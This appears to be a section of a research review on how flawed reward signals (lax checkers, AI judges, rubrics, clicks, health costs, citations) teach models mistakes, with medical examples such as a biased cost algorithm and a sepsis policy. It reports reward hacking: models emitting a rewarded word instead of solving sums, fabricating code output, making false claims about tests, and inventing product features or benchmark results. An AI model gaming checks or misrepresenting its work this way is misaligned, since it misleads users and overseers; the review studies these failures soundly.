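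Rajan found security failures among the rewarded fixes. In the SWE-agent-LM-32B data, one fix made a login system stop requiring an encrypted connection and stop checking how requests were signed. In another training set, a fix sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the user had chosen a setting meant to prevent that. Both fixes passed their tests. The audit did not measure security separately or trace these errors to pretraining, so it doesn't show how common inherited insecure habits are.

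Tests with malicious inputs would distinguish the two methods during training. For habits that are hard to test, developers can add a second condition to the reward. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) identified eight bad habits of an AI agent, the most common being false claims about tests. They restarted the agent from a point just before such a mistake, and rewarded it only if it passed the tests and an AI judge confirmed that it had avoided the habit. The habits they measured became 43–57% less frequent on new examples. The same method might work for a known insecure habit, provided the judge recognises it.

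### Keys made of expert opinion

In medicine, law and much of science, an answer key often records what experts believed when it was written. In 2000, American paediatricians advised keeping peanuts from children at high risk of allergy until the age of three. A 2015 trial then found that eating peanuts from infancy prevented most peanut allergies in such children, and the official advice changed. A model trained on an answer key from 2005 would have lost reward for giving the better advice. A legal answer key can become wrong as soon as a higher court overturns a precedent.

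For long answers, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. The judge may misapply a criterion, or the rubric may reward the wrong things. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which, with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend. Yet other AI judges, working without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts.

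A better judge therefore doesn't correct a bad rubric. Basing the rubric on a reference answer can help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 32.0 for models trained with rubrics written without them. Reference answers still reflect their authors' opinions, so they cannot correct a mistake that the profession shares.

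Scientific tasks with numerical answers are easier to audit. Rajan corrupted correct outputs for 40 such tasks in known ways and resubmitted them. Five tasks accepted clearly wrong outputs, and Rajan fixed four of those tasks. The fifth accepted a map of magnetic properties with every value multiplied by 1.34. To fix that task, an expert must decide how far the standard method may underestimate the true values.

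### Learning to satisfy a lax checker

A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the task. If the checker accepts a flawed answer, perhaps one the model produced by accident, training makes such answers more common, whether or not the model has any notion of cheating.

Egashira and colleagues tested when this happens by making a checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it and still did the sum, so accuracy improved but levelled off early. When the word was "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

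To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues averaged the true advantage $A^*$, computed with a correct checker, over the set $S_t$ of answers that contain a pattern $t$:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i\in S_t}A^*(y_i)$$

A negative value means that answers with the pattern are worse than average. Rewarding such a pattern can destroy the model's ability to do the task if the pattern is common before training, but a rare one usually fades. A common misconception already appears often in the model's answers before training, so if a checker accepts it, the model can earn the reward without discovering anything new.

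This also happens with checkers that nobody has deliberately weakened. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which an AI judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker every tenth step was enough to restore most of the progress when accuracy had only levelled off. When the faulty checker rewarded the word "python", preventing a collapse required a correct check every second step. Even then, the models usually learned to do the sum while still producing the rewarded word.

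## Measured outcomes that stand in for what matters

A model can learn an old mistake from an outcome that is real and correctly recorded. Spending on patients understates how ill they are if they struggle to get treatment. Survival figures depend on which patients doctors chose to treat, and no one can observe how a patient would have fared on a treatment they didn't receive. Medical researchers ran into all of these problems years before the recent experiments that train language models on clicks, sales and citations.

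### When spending stands in for illness

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year. The hospital they studied automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

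The study compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' later costs and health. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, \$5,147 and \$4,995 at the median score. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Among people with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost \$1,801 less a year because they received less care, so an accurate forecast of cost understated their needs. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between patients with the same score, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

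The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
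| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data from 3.7 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

Human judgement had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. A more accurate forecast of cost would not have helped. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure.

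The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because a condition counts only after a doctor has diagnosed it. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. These measurements still leave out people who never see a doctor.

### When the record reflects past decisions

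Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors are unsure how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to derive a treatment policy from intensive-care records. The policy chose doses every four hours to maximise the chance of surviving 90 days. They estimated that its choices were better than the doctors', and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

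Survival is a much better target than cost, but the records show only what happened to patients under the treatments their doctors chose. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among severely ill patients and from 10% to 8% among mildly ill ones. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, with 1,000 patients in each group:

| Deaths | Severe cases | Mild cases | All patients |
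|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 320 of 800 (40%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 328 of 900 (36%) |
| Without the drug | 100 of 200 (50%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 190 of 1,100 (17%) |

The drug helps patients in both severity groups, yet overall, patients who receive it die twice as often. This happens because severity affects both who gets the drug and who dies, which is called confounding. If the records include severity, a model can compare equally ill patients. If doctors judged severity by something nobody wrote down, such as how a patient looked, the model has only the overall death rates and will learn to withhold a helpful drug, and more records of the same kind would only increase its confidence in that error.

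Testing the policy on old records has the same weakness. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which in its basic form estimates the value of a new policy as

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the result for patient $i$, $s_t$ is the patient's recorded condition at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the treatment the doctors gave. A patient whose treatment the new policy would never have chosen gets a weight of zero, so the estimate depends on patients whose doctors made choices similar to the policy's. If those doctors chose treatments for reasons that weren't recorded, their patients may have been healthier to begin with, and the weights cannot correct for that.

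The number of patients who count may be small. The average stay lasted about 14 steps. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time at each step, independently of the other steps, only about one patient in 16,000 would match a strict policy throughout.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that when they applied this method, a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method scores a no-drug policy using only the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. They argued that the same bias could not explain their own policy's score, because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. Their reply answers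 the specific objection, but it also confirms that the method can give a high score to a dangerous policy. They also accepted that little can be inferred from the records where the policy and the doctors disagree, and any improvement would have to come from those cases.

For safety, the researchers restricted the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. It could choose the best of these but could not discover rarely used ones, because the records contain little evidence of what those do. The researchers stressed that the system needed testing on new patients before any clinical use.

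Later work supports that caution. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag with simulated sepsis patients, in which a policy was learned without data on the patients' blood sugar or whether they had diabetes. The estimate of its performance from past records was optimistic, but the policy did badly when they ran it in the simulator. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a study of how AI advice affects intensive-care physicians, still estimated the value of the AI's treatments by comparison with past clinicians' policy. Experts also rated the quality of treatments, which adds a second measure, though they may share the doctors' assumptions.

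### Training on clicks

A measured result can correct a false claim only if the result tends to be worse when the claim is false. Clicks on an advertisement don't meet this condition, because readers click before they have seen the product. An ad claiming that a tea "flushes out toxins" may get more clicks than an honest ad because many readers believe the myth.

Meta used click data to train AdLlama, a language model with 7 billion parameters that suggests variations on an advertiser's text in Meta's advertising software. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text and labelled the version with the higher click rate as preferred. They fitted a reward model to these pairs and used it to train AdLlama.

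In a ten-week trial in 2024, 34,849 American advertisers were randomly given either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The trial did not include a version trained on raters' preferences, so it shows only the benefit over imitation.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They report neither sales nor the accuracy of the ads, so the trial doesn't show whether AdLlama made more false claims. Advertisers had to approve each text, which may have stopped some false claims, but advertisers also profit from clicks.

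The training data had the other two weaknesses too. Meta's system favours the best-performing versions of an ad, so past click rates may partly reflect who saw each version. The data also had no click rates for texts that advertisers never ran.

### Training on simulated sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025) did check for false claims in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each task, GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 customers, voters or users, who chose between two texts. El and Zou trained the models on the texts that most of the audience preferred, and in one version also on the audience's comments. GPT-4o then looked for misrepresentation in the pitches and disinformation in the other texts. The table shows how often it found either before and after training with comments.

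| Task | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models had instructions to stay truthful. But the simulated customers saw only the pitches and never received the case, so the model could not lose a sale by inventing the material.

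However, the models did not mainly learn to make false claims. When people compared pitches from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Llama's social media posts became more accurate after training. Audiences that cannot check claims do little to discourage false ones, though they do not always reward them.

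### Training on citations

Citations take longer to arrive and come from people who may have tried the work themselves. If a method fails, other researchers can abandon it, so a false claim could in principle receive fewer citations. But it could still receive many if a whole field shares the assumption behind it.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, using 720,341 such pairs. Their best model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. They call the reward verifiable, since anyone can count citations, but they also describe citations as the preferences of a community. The trained models also became better at predicting peer-review scores and online attention, which suggests that much of what they learned was what researchers and readers tend to like.

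One of these models then served as the judge for training a second model to propose research ideas. Nobody tested the ideas, but a panel of three AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When the judge had not been trained on citations, the panel still preferred the trained model's ideas 73.0% of the time, so citations accounted for only part of the gain.

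In a similar experiment, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, 2026) trained a model on predicted citation levels, and the share of its ideas that a majority of AI judges considered impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. The description of one idea judged impactful, a method for detecting fake faces, includes the claim that the method achieves record results on two benchmarks, although no one had built it. The reason given for the favourable verdict was the idea's technical detail, so the invented results may not have helped, but they evidently did not prevent the verdict.

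Real citations might eventually have exposed the claim, but the reward came from a model that scored each idea in advance, based on what it had learned from older papers. Silver and Sutton hoped to avoid this kind of prejudgement.

### When behaviour is a preference

A click or a purchase is a preference expressed through action. Jiang and colleagues describe AdLlama's training as between preference training and verifiable rewards, with thousands of Facebook users rating each text by clicking or not. They fitted its reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for human ratings.

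Behaviour has some advantages over stated opinions. Buyers spend their own money, and averaging many clicks cancels scattered errors, though not a myth that most readers believe. A rater with the product description could catch the invented silicone, but a thousand customers who see only the pitch could not. Correcting false beliefs depends more on what people know when they respond than on whether they give a rating or make a purchase. This is also why hindsight ratings worked better in the shopping experiment.

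Suppose an exaggerated pitch sells 110 watch cases, of which customers return 30, while an honest pitch sells 100, of which customers return 5. A reward for sales favours the exaggerated pitch by 110 to 100, but a reward for cases kept favours the honest pitch by 95 to 80. Both signals record what customers did, but customers decide whether to keep a case after they have seen what it is made of.

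### Ways to detect a bad proxy

The easiest way to test a measured outcome is usually to check a sample against a second measure. In the health-cost study, this required patients' medical records as well as their bills. An advertising company could compare a sample of its ads with the products. But the second measure must not share the first one's flaw. The number of doctor's visits, for example, would understate the needs of people with poor access to care, just as spending does.

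A randomised trial controls for confounding because chance decides who gets which treatment. It does not fix a bad measure, and Meta's trial measured clicks again. If one view in 1,000 leads to a purchase, measuring sales instead would take about 32 times as many views to detect the same relative improvement as it does with a click rate of 3.1%. In medicine, a trial also requires treating real patients as the policy recommends, and some may do worse than they would have under their doctors' decisions.

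Waiting longer can reveal harm that an early measure misses. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival partly because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can lead to worse survival. But the results arrive later, and more things besides the treatment affect them. Citations can take years to accumulate, and Tong and colleagues note that some influential papers receive few at first.

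None of these tests helps with options that nobody tries. A hospital could offer extra care to a few randomly chosen low-scoring patients, and an advertising platform could show some texts that its reward model predicts will fail. Those places and views would probably have done more good elsewhere, but without these trials the hospital and the platform cannot find out whether the low scores were right.
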